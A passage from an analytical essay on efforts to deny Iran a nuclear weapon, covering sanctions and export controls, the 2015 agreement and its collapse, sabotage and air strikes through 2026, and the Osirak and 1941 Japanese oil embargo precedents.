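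Iran could also get around some controls by buying through other countries. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* describes how this trade supplied military industry in general. In 2024, 95 percent of the United Arab Emirates' direct non-oil exports to Iran had come from other countries. Emirati authorities respected UN sanctions but usually did not enforce American or European ones.

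As in the CoCom years, European and Japanese controls generally stop applying after the first sale. A German company can therefore sell a computerised controller to a Chinese manufacturer, which puts it in a machine tool and sells the tool to Iran. Chinese tools are less accurate than the best European and Japanese ones, but CSIS considers them largely adequate for Iran's needs.

### Oil, banks and the growth in centrifuges

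The economic sanctions worked mainly through banks. A 2010 American law threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks. A bank in Seoul, for example, could lose far more without access to dollars than it could earn from Iranian customers. At the end of June 2012 the United States extended these penalties to banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank, and on 1 July the European Union stopped importing Iranian oil (Brookings 2012). Some Asian countries kept buying smaller amounts, but from 2013 most of their payments had to stay in accounts in the buyer's country.

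The table combines figures from Donilon's speech and UN inspection reports with common estimates of oil exports.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Low-enriched uranium produced so far | Oil exports per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | More than 5,000 | About 1,000 kg | More than 2 million barrels |
| November 2011 | About 8,000 | About 4,900 kg | About 2.5 million barrels |
| November 2013 | About 19,000 | About 10,400 kg | Just over 1 million barrels |

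Iran's oil income roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, yet the country added centrifuges about five times as fast as in the previous three years. The oil sanctions did not cut off the program's money. Enrichment cost little compared with the state budget, and the government could keep funding it while ordinary Iranians paid more for imports and lost their savings to inflation. In November 2011, some experts already thought the sanctions had mostly punished ordinary people and united Iran's political factions, according to *Experts Cast Doubt on Iran Sanctions Strategy*, an account by NIAC, an Iranian-American group that favours diplomacy.

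The number of centrifuges makes the program look stronger than it was. Only about half of the 19,000 were enriching uranium, and about 18,000 were of the oldest design. Annual production of enriched uranium roughly doubled after 2011, much less than the pace of installation would suggest. Iran may have installed many of the machines partly to have something to trade.

The fall in oil income does not prove that sanctions changed Iranian policy. The election of Hassan Rouhani in June 2013 is better evidence, because he had campaigned on easing the country's isolation and his government reached an interim nuclear agreement that November. But both sides were moving toward an agreement before he took office. American and Iranian officials had already met secretly in Oman, where the Americans indicated in March 2013 that they might accept limited enrichment in Iran.

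### The 2015 agreement

The full agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, ended much of the denial in return for limits and inspections. Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 and could enrich uranium with only about 5,060 of them. It stored most of the others under seal rather than destroying them. For 15 years it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at no more than 3.67 percent. In December 2015 it shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. It also removed the core of its unfinished heavy-water reactor and filled the core with concrete.

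Inspectors gained daily access to the enrichment plants and could monitor Iran's uranium mines and centrifuge workshops for 20 years or more. Monitoring the workshops mattered because inspectors who watch only the known plants cannot tell whether new centrifuges have gone to a secret one.

American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran would have fewer centrifuges to enrich uranium, and its smaller stockpile would force it to start mostly from natural uranium. Most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade is done by the time it reaches 4 percent, so shipping the stockpile abroad added a lot of time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran’s Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* describes the goal as at least a year to produce a weapon, but the estimate covered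 only the material, and building a usable bomb would have taken longer.

In return, the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016, and the Security Council ended its earlier resolutions. For ten years, however, countries were to send proposed sales of nuclear and dual-use goods through a supervised procurement channel. For example, if an Italian company wanted to sell pumps on the dual-use list to an Iranian chemical plant, the Italian government would submit the sale to the Security Council with the buyer's promise about how it would use them. A working group of the countries in the agreement would review the sale, and the Council would normally follow the group's advice. The Italian government also had to be able to check how the plant used the pumps.

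The channel gave Iran a legal way to buy equipment for its permitted nuclear work and for civilian industry. It also made smuggling easier to recognise, because Iran could no longer blame secret purchases on the lack of a legal route. Companies used it only a few dozen times in its first years, partly because banks remained wary of Iranian business, so there is little evidence of how well it would have handled a large volume of trade.

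The 2015 nuclear agreement gained more time than denial alone had. In 2013, after decades of embargoes and seven years of UN sanctions, Iran was two or three months from having enough material for a bomb. Less than three years later it was about a year away, and inspectors could see far more of its nuclear work. But these gains depended on Iran's continued consent, and many of the limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years.

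### The American withdrawal and Iran's expansion

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. His administration restored American sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. European governments wanted to preserve the agreement, but most large European companies gave up business with Iran to keep their access to the American market. By common estimates, Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to well under 1 million in 2019.

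Iran stayed within the limits for about a year while it waited to see whether the other parties could keep trading with it. It then exceeded the limit on the size of its stockpile and, soon after, the limit on the level of enrichment. In late 2020, after a leading figure in the program was killed, Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent. Iran began enriching to 60 percent after an attack on Natanz in April 2021. It also replaced many old centrifuges with better ones, having learned to make more of the parts at home.

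By 2024, American officials thought Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in a week or two. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israel attacked in June 2025. If enriched further, that was enough for about ten bombs.

The renewed sanctions cut oil sales at least as sharply as the earlier ones but did not produce a new agreement. They were not the only cause of Iran's nuclear expansion, since Iran began enriching uranium to 20 and 60 percent in response to violence. Some of the growth also came after 2021, when the Biden administration was offering to revive the agreement and Iran was selling more oil again, mostly to China. But Iran observed the agreement's limits until the United States left, and it probably would not have broken them so soon if the sanctions relief had continued.

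### How the UN sanctions returned

The negotiators of the 2015 agreement worried that if Iran broke it, Russia or China would veto new UN sanctions. They therefore agreed that any party could notify the Security Council of a serious violation, and the old sanctions resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto continued suspension, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions.

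Britain, France and Germany started this process in late August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Iran said it had made workable proposals and that the United States had refused to accept progress made with the Europeans. Keeping the resolutions suspended required nine votes, and on 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour.

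The Security Council's six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force on 27 September, New York time. They again forbade Iran to enrich uranium and restricted its missile work and arms trade. The European Union restored its own sanctions, and it and Japan tightened controls on industrial goods. Russia and China denied that the Europeans had the right to use the snapback procedure (IntelliNews, *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*). This gave two of the most important suppliers an excuse not to comply.

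Iran already had little access to Western markets, and the Council on Foreign Relations judged the returning measures more important for security than for the economy. Iran immediately responded by saying it would suspend a weeks-old arrangement for resuming cooperation with inspectors. The Europeans had used their last major leverage when nobody outside Iran could verify where its most dangerous uranium was.

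### Whether pressure produced the agreement or the growth

The main evidence that pressure produced the agreement is what Iran asked for. Its negotiators wanted access to oil markets and banks, and without the sanctions the United States would have had much less to offer them. In 2015 they accepted limits that they had rejected when sanctions were lighter. Rouhani's election suggests that many Iranians also wanted to trade nuclear limits for sanctions relief.

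Critics of the pressure point out that Iran kept building centrifuges until the United States changed its position. In 2005 Iran proposed starting with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, as a first step towards a larger plant. The Europeans, with American backing, insisted that Iran have none. The 2015 agreement let Iran keep about 6,000, including those barred from enriching uranium. The Stimson Center credits the Obama administration's acceptance of low-level enrichment with making the agreement possible.

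Stricker and Dubowitz, in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, reject both the agreement and the idea that diplomacy restrained Iran. They argue that the program grew under successive American presidents, including during periods of diplomacy, and that the agreement would have let it grow enormously once its limits expired. Their point about expiry is fair, but Iran's stockpile and number of centrifuges fell sharply after 2015, and most of the later growth came after the United States left the agreement.

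The record best fits the view that the agreement needed both sanctions and a concession on enrichment. From 2006 to 2012, Iran faced growing pressure and a demand to stop enriching, and it expanded its program. From 2013 to 2015, it faced heavy pressure and an offer it could accept, and it agreed to limits. After 2018, the pressure returned, along with an American demand for no enrichment, and Iran expanded its program again. The United States never offered to accept enrichment while sanctions were light, except perhaps in the first years of the agreement, so nobody knows whether the concession would have been enough without heavy sanctions.

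Supply controls delayed Iran's program by some years by keeping its equipment poor, and negotiators used that time to secure limits in the 2015 agreement. After 2018 the United States gave up those limits without getting better ones. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium then grew, which meant other governments would have less warning of a bomb and strengthened the argument in Israel and Washington for attacking first.

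In 2026, after a second and larger round of strikes, the two governments tried another exchange. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that in June President Trump signed a preliminary agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could sell its oil freely. The US Treasury issued a 60-day licence for oil sales on 22 June but revoked it from 7 July, according to *US Revokes Iran Oil License* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Treasury withdrew further sanctions exemptions in August. In November mediators from Qatar and Pakistan reportedly proposed limiting enrichment to 3.67 percent, the 2015 level. The next day Iran's security chief repeated that the country would not send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*,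 although Iran had done so under the 2015 agreement.

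## Sabotage, killings and air strikes against Iran's nuclear program

Sanctions and supply controls made it harder for Iran to buy centrifuge parts, but did nothing about the machines it already had. Around 2009, other countries began to destroy those machines and kill the people who worked on them. Most of the early attacks were covert. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the program openly, and on 28 February 2026 they started a much larger war. By late 2026 there was no sign that Iran was enriching uranium, but inspectors had not seen its most dangerous material for about a year and a half.

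### What Stuxnet destroyed

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Security researchers identified it in June 2010. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged making it.

That December, David Albright, a former UN inspector, and two colleagues at his Institute for Science and International Security used UN inspection reports to estimate the damage. They found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and thought Stuxnet was the likely reason. Some of the losses may have been ordinary failures, because Iran's oldest centrifuges broke often.

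In a 2013 article in the *RUSI Journal*, the researcher Ivanka Barzashka objected that the plant's output had kept rising. Inspection figures support this. Natanz's monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose from about 85 kilograms in mid-2009 to about 120 in the spring of 2010, even though the number of working centrifuges fell from about 4,900 to 3,800. She argued that the worm may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed.

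Albright and Barzashka could both be right, since output can rise and still be lower than it would have been. At the spring 2010 rate, another 1,000 machines would have added about 30 kilograms a month. Iran had roughly as many machines running in November 2010 as before the losses, so it may have lost a year of that extra output, or about three months of the plant's production. Obama administration officials estimated a delay of 18 months to two years, according to a 2012 *New York Times* report. Idle machines, which made up more than half of those installed in early 2010, may explain the gap between the two figures. Nobody outside Iran knows how many of these its engineers held back while looking for the fault.

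Iran replaced the centrifuges and tightened its computer security. It also built up its own hacking forces, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on dozens of American banks between 2011 and 2013.

### The killings of scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi. Iran blamed Israel. The killings did not visibly slow the growth of enrichment. Abbasi recovered and later ran the country's nuclear agency. Iranian officials accused UN inspectors of leaking scientists' names, which gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors away from its nuclear staff.

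The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 had clearer consequences. He had led Iran's weapons research before it stopped in 2003. Within days parliament passed its law on 20 percent enrichment, which also required the government to restrict inspections unless sanctions eased. Legislators had drafted the bill before he died, so the killing probably sped up its passage rather than caused it. In February 2021 Iran ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the 2015 agreement.

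Israel killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists in June 2025, according to *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025). The Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'* reports that Albright's institute judged that Iran might take far longer to recover from this loss than from earlier ones, because the killings removed experienced managers as well as technical experts. But Citrinowicz (2026), an Iran specialist at an Israeli research institute, argues in *Significant achievements — Yet Iran's nuclear challenge remains unresolved* that losing particular people does not erase decades of accumulated expertise.

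India's rocket engineers and Pakistan's centrifuge engineers both struggled with designs when they could not consult the designers, which supports the institute's view. But Iran's scientists had worked on these problems for more than twenty years and had time to train successors. The number they trained is unknown outside Iran.

### The Natanz explosions and 60 percent enrichment

In July 2020 an explosion heavily damaged the plant at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Iran responded by starting to build a replacement about 1.5 kilometres away, deep inside a mountain that Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Experts thought the new plant was still not operating in August 2026, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. The explosion left Iran without a purpose-built factory for at least six years, although Iran assembled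 centrifuges elsewhere during that time. The explosion also led Iran to build a site that may survive the heaviest American bombs. A State Department planner had predicted in 1964 that China would react to an attack in the same way.

A second explosion, on 11 April 2021, cut the power to the enrichment halls at Natanz. An Iranian legislator said it had ruined thousands of centrifuges, and intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that repairs would take at least nine months. Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew about half as fast that quarter as in the one before. Two days after the explosion, Iran announced it would enrich to 60 percent, and began within the week.

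This is the best available test of whether sabotage provokes escalation, because Iran responded so quickly and President Rouhani publicly described the response as an answer to the attack. Iran had no pressing civilian need for uranium enriched to that level, which takes about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

But Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had already said in February 2021 that the country might enrich uranium to 60 percent. Talks on reviving the 2015 agreement had also begun in Vienna five days before the explosion, which gave Iran a reason to want something new to bargain with. An escalation can follow sabotage without being caused by it. Iran first enriched uranium to 20 percent in February 2010, while centrifuges were failing at Natanz, but this was four months before anyone publicly identified Stuxnet. The decision followed the collapse of a plan to supply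 fuel for a research reactor.

The attack probably determined when Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, and made that step politically easier. It does not explain why Iran, which had only about 10 kilograms of 60 percent uranium by August 2021, kept producing it for four years. Iran's choice also shows a weakness of using sabotage to buy time, because a small number of good centrifuges can enrich low-enriched uranium to 60 percent. Iran could therefore move closer to a bomb while most of the damaged plant was still under repair.

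### The June 2025 strikes

Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, shortly before American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold a sixth round of talks. The United States joined just over a week later with bombs designed for buried targets. Together they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Albright's institute used UN inspection reports to estimate that the strikes destroyed 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The strikes also wrecked the plant at Isfahan that could turn uranium gas into the metal a bomb requires.

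Davenport notes that neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Even so, both feared how close Iran had come to being able to build one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study of Iranian strategy from 2023 to 2025, describes how Iran tried to use this ability as a deterrent. In April 2024, while waiting for Israel to retaliate for an Iranian missile attack, Iranian officials openly threatened to build nuclear weapons for the first time. Israel's response was limited, and the officials may have concluded that the threat had worked.

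Over the next six months Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and exposed the limits of Iran's missiles. Iran toned down its nuclear rhetoric while quietly doing more work relevant to a weapon. Fuhrmann, who also studied civilian nuclear cooperation, has argued that a state without a bomb can still deter attack if it can make bomb material, has a lot at stake and does not make its intention to build a weapon obvious. Iran arguably met all three conditions but was attacked anyway. The study concludes that the program made Iran a target. If so, the expansion after 2018 harmed Iran's security as well as that of other countries.

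Iran fired missiles at Israel for the rest of the 12-day war. It also fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, after warning the United States. Its parliament drafted a bill to leave the Nonproliferation Treaty but instead passed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under that law, inspectors could return only if Iran received assurances about the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists and about its right to enrich uranium.

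### The war that began in February 2026

The opening strikes of the 2026 war killed Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. CBS News' *Satellite images show Iranian sites before and after airstrikes* reports that American forces hit more than 1,250 targets in the first two days. They concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms factories. Israel attacked more of the nuclear targets, especially sites where it believed Iran was designing or testing bomb parts. The Jerusalem Post lists a partly underground complex called Min Zadai and two universities among these sites. The enrichment plants, already in ruins, suffered little new damage.

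Iran's recovery time is unusually clear for one target, the Taleghan 2 building in the Parchin military complex. Israel destroyed it in October 2024, as satellite images in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* (2024) show. By January 2026 Iran had built a large, heavily fortified replacement on the site, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). Israel hit it again that March, SOFX's *Israel Destroys Rebuilt Iranian Nuclear Site, Netanyahu Confirms Scientists Killed in Strikes* (2026) reports. The first attack therefore set the site back by about 15 months at most, and the second attack required a larger war.

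Iran responded mainly by choking shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, causing a global energy crisis. A truce in April did not last. In September, American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran's government felt it better understood its own strengths and the limits of American pressure, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026). In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the United States was blockading Iranian ports and that peace talks had stalled.

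### How long Iran would need to build a bomb

According to a May 2026 Reuters report, which ran in the Miami Herald as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program*, American intelligence agencies believed before June 2025 that Iran could make the material for a bomb and build one in about three to six months. After the attacks that month, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, and two months of war in 2026 did not change it.

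Other estimates differ widely. The table combines figures from the Miami Herald, Davenport, Ynet and Vilches Arguello (2026), *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*.

| When | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence agencies | 3–6 months to a bomb |
| June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | Program set back "maybe a few months" |
| June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Set back "many years" |
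| July 2025 | Pentagon | Set back 1–2 years |
| After June 2025 | US intelligence agencies | 9–12 months to a bomb |
| May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | Unchanged |
| May 2026 | Institute for Science and International Security | Low chance of success even over 1–2 years |
| August 2026 | James Acton, Carnegie Endowment | Less than a year to a bomb, possibly much less |

Some of these figures are estimates of the time Iran would need to restore its old program, and others of the time it would need to build one bomb. Iran could need years to rebuild its three large plants but could still produce one bomb much sooner, because it would not need large plants to finish enriching the uranium it already has. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* says that Americans usually estimate the time to a weapon that a missile could carry, while Israelis estimate the time to a crude device.

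In May 2026, American intelligence and Albright's institute disagreed about how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon after the new strikes, and this disagreement is harder to resolve. The institute studied satellite images and found that the strikes had destroyed at least six sites linked to weapons work, and possibly three more. It concluded that Iran would now need much longer and would probably fail on its first attempt. American intelligence left its estimate unchanged, which officials explained partly by saying that American forces had concentrated on conventional targets.

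The agencies and the institute may also have been answering slightly different questions. An agency can believe that a bomb would take nine months to a year if the work went well, while the institute believes that it probably would not go well. Satellite images reliably show that a building is gone, but they are poor evidence of what was inside it or whether Iran had moved the equipment. The agencies have secret sources, though Reuters relied on anonymous accounts of their conclusions. The institute has a strong case that the killings and the loss of test sites made failure more likely. Its case for a delay of years is weaker, because most of the uranium survived and Iran has rebuilt before.

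More than a year after the June 2025 strikes, satellite images showed no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment or rebuilt its centrifuge factories above ground. This is the best evidence that force worked, and the interruption is longer than those caused by Stuxnet or the 2021 explosion. Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026) reports that Albright said in June 2026 that the old centrifuge program "no longer exists". But satellite images cannot show work inside tunnels, where any new activity would probably take place.

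### What inspectors can no longer see

Inspectors have been unable to verify the location of Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent since the bombing began. The International Atomic Energy Agency believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. Albright's institute estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms are there, up to 80 are at Fordow, and the rest is at Natanz. The uranium is in containers about the size of scuba tanks, so if Iran could reach them, it could move them without large vehicles.

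In June 2026 Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the approaches to its uranium, according to *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). This protects the uranium from an American raid, which officials in Washington had considered. It also makes it harder for Iran to retrieve the uranium quickly, although American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

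The agency also has no information about an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel started bombing that morning. The agency told its members in a confidential report on 13 November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Israel also believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain after the 2025 war (Edelson, *Israel believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges to deeply buried mountain tunnels*, 2026). If Israel is right, the estimate of 22,000 destroyed machines leaves out an important part of what Iran still has.

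Bombing also destroyed evidence. By August 2025 Iran had demolished and cleared damaged research buildings at a site in Tehran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Shows Sanitization Effort at the Attacked Mojdeh Site* interprets this as an attempt to hide traces of weapons research from future inspectors.

Iran promised to readmit inspectors under the preliminary peace agreement of June 2026, and the agency's head said that visits would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). By November inspectors had seen only the Russian-fuelled power reactor at Bushehr. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss wider monitoring while President Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief again ruled out inspections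 under threat and objected that the agency had not condemned the attacks (Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), Iranian state media).

Iran's argument is partly an excuse, since the treaty obliges it to accept inspections and it restricted them before anyone bombed it. But The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Iran told the agency's members that nobody could guarantee that inspectors' findings would not help the United States choose targets. That worry is real, because as long as Washington and Israel threaten new strikes, they can also use any accurate answer Iran gives about its uranium to decide where to strike.

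Losing inspection can cancel the benefit of delay, because a longer route to a bomb only helps if somebody notices that Iran has started. At the midpoints of the American estimates, that route would have taken four and a half months before the strikes and ten and a half months after them. Inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants regularly before June 2025. If they had noticed a rush to a bomb within two weeks, other governments would have had four months to react. After the strikes, governments would have at least that long only if their intelligence agencies noticed within six and a half months. If the agencies took eight months, governments would have two and a half months to react.

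Israel's record of finding Iranian sites and scientists suggests that its agencies might well notice in time. Even so, the attacks compare poorly with diplomacy, because the 2015 agreement delayed the program for at least as long, with inspectors in place and no war.

### Osirak and the danger of a secret program

Supporters of preventive attack often cite Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. France had supplied the reactor, and Israel feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor or got a bomb.

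The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources available after Saddam's fall. Before the attack, Iraq was interested in the option of a bomb but had no dedicated weapons program. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have monitored it. Three months after the attack, Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to lead a secret effort to enrich uranium. The program was inefficient, and enrichment was slower and more difficult than the plutonium route. Even so, by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and inspectors had missed most of the work.

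Iraq had been at war with Iran since 1980, so Saddam might have started a weapons program even without the attack. Jafar's release so soon after the attack suggests that it at least hastened Saddam's decision. The strike removed a route to a bomb that outsiders could have monitored, and Iraq replaced it with a larger effort that they could not monitor.

Syria is a better precedent for the use of force. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and no replacement has come to light, though Syria had relied heavily on North Korean help and civil war began four years later. Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, groups Syria with Iraq as countries that redoubled their efforts after an attack, but there is little evidence that Syria did.

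Iran resembles Iraq more than Syria, and it would start from a much stronger position than Iraq did in 1981. The Arms Control Association estimates that with its existing uranium and about 100 advanced centrifuges, Iran could make enough material for one bomb within weeks. A workshop for that many centrifuges would be far easier to hide than Natanz. Citrinowicz also warns that the attacks may have strengthened the position of Iranians who think only a bomb can protect the country.

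Israel watches Iran more closely than it watched Iraq in the 1980s, and it has shown that it will attack again. Takeyh (2026) reports in *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* that Israeli policymakers call this approach "mowing the grass", meaning repeated strikes that delay an Iranian bomb without solving the problem. The strikes could keep Iran from getting a bomb for many years, but only if Israel or the United States finds every important site and accepts the risk of another war each time. One missed workshop could be enough for Iran to build a bomb, and the attacks have given Iran more reason to want one.

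## When denial pushes a rival towards war: the 1941 oil embargo on Japan

In the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off Japan's oil. A little over four months later, Japan bombed Pearl Harbor and began conquering Southeast Asia. Here the target of denial attacked, whereas in Iran's case the governments that had tried denial for decades eventually went to war themselves. The embargo is the best historical evidence that withholding goods can bring on a war, although Japan was already fighting one in China.

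### Why a weakening state might fight now

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in his book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that peace depends more on the trade a state expects than on the trade it has now. A state that expects trade to continue has a lot to lose by fighting, while one that expects to be cut off may go to war to secure its supplies. Copeland calls this trade expectations theory, and he debates it with three critics in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016).

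In Copeland's example, a country with an economy of 100 units grows to 110 by trading. Its industries come to rely on imports, so if a supplier cuts it off, output falls to 85 rather than back to 100. Patrick Shea objects that the country could reorganise its industries and return to 100 in time. Copeland answers that the country's rivals would have grown in the meantime, and that Japan's leaders feared falling behind the United States and the Soviet Union.

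Even so, a compromise would usually leave both sides better off than a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains that they may fail to reach one because of a commitment problem, in which a state that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to today's bargain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 100 points a year for ten years. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 100 points by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 500 − 100 = 400 points to each, so both would rather split the prize evenly and get 500. Now suppose one state has lost its fuel supplies, and its chance of winning will fall to 20 percent next year. A war over the remaining nine years would then be worth only 9 × 20 − 100 = 80 points to it, so its rival could impose any peace that gave it at least 80. Even if the weakening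 state received the whole prize this year, waiting would bring it at most 180 points, compared with 400 for fighting now. An even split for ten years would still be better than war for both sides, but the weakening state has no reason to believe the split would last.

Fearon stresses that such a state fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

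### From scrap iron to oil

Japan invaded China in 1937, and the United States responded slowly. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army War College, describes how the controls built up. In July 1940 President Roosevelt banned sales to Japan of high-octane aviation fuel and some grades of steel and scrap iron. The ban was extended to all scrap iron in September, to iron ore and steel in December, and to copper in January 1941. Japan's steel industry had to draw on stockpiles and run well below capacity.

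Most oil kept flowing to Japan. The country imported about 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States. The only other convenient source large enough was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Japan negotiated for more of the colony's resources, but the talks failed and in June 1941 it decided to recall its delegation, according to JACAR's *The 29th Imperial General Headquarters and Government Liaison Conference*, a page from Japan's official archive of Asian historical records.

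In late July Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could attack the Indies and British Malaya. Roosevelt met the Japanese ambassador on 24 July, as the move was beginning. According to Welles's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State* (1941), the president said he had let oil go to Japan for two years because cutting it off would have given Japan a reason to seize the Indies. He offered to seek an international guarantee of Indochina's neutrality if Japan withdrew. Two days later, with no agreement, he froze Japanese assets in the United States.

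Under the freeze, a Japanese importer needed an export licence from the State Department and a permit from the Treasury to release the money. Record argues that Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing and tighten the controls when it suited him. Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury wanted harsher measures and refused every application. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too. When Roosevelt learned in August that all oil shipments had stopped, he let the embargo stand.

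Historians disagree about how deliberate the embargo was. Record considers Roosevelt's reasons unclear. Lehmann (2009) concludes that the embargo was purposeful and grew out of American policy dating back to the years after the First World War. Copeland argues that Roosevelt kept the embargo to draw Japan south. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June, and a Japan with plenty of oil might have attacked the Soviets from the east. Japan's leaders had decided to be ready for such an attack if a good opportunity arose. But Roosevelt had spent two years trying to keep Japan out of the Indies, so Copeland's explanation requires that he changed his mind within weeks.

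Roosevelt's military advisers saw that the freeze could lead to war. Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War* that Admiral Harold Stark, the navy's chief, advised against it. *The Fatal Turn*, a chapter of American military history, reports that war planners also objected because the order might force Japan to fight for oil. Acheson thought that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. The attack did lead to disaster for Japan, but its leaders were comparing war with the decline they expected if they did nothing.

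### How much oil was left

Three days after the freeze, Japan's economic planners calculated how soon the country would need fresh supplies. The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) covers fourteen materials, none of which would last more than about six months. These figures left out stocks the armed forces held, so they made the shortage look more immediate than it was.

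In September, the board's president, Teiichi Suzuki, gave the country's leaders a longer estimate. In *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (Suzuki, 1941), he said that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, no matter how strictly the government rationed civilians. The table lists these estimates with others that Morton and Record report.

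| Source | What the estimate covered | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Planning Board, July 1941 | Heavy oil, excluding stocks already with the armed forces | 1½ months |
| Admiral Nagano, after the freeze | Fuel for the fleet in wartime | 18 months |
| Suzuki, September 1941 | Liquid fuel, with strict civilian rationing | 9–10 months |
| Prime Minister Tojo, November 1941 | Petroleum for military use | 2 years |
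| Record, in retrospect | All oil at normal consumption | 18–24 months |

The estimates differ partly because a fleet at war burns far more fuel than one in port. By all of them, Japan's oil would last two years at most. A navy that meant to fight for new supplies also had to start well before it ran out of fuel.

Suzuki thought Japan could seize the main points in Southeast Asia in three or four months, begin getting oil, rubber and tin after about six months, and make full use of them after two years. In the meantime, industrial output might fall by half. The plan therefore depended on Japan having enough fuel left to conquer the region and then last until the new supplies arrived.

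### From September to December

At a conference with the emperor on 6 September, Japan's leaders agreed to continue talks while preparing for war. If they saw no prospect of their demands being met by early October, they would decide to fight, according to the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*. One of their minimum demands was that the United States and Britain stop obstructing Japan's efforts to settle the war in China on its own terms.

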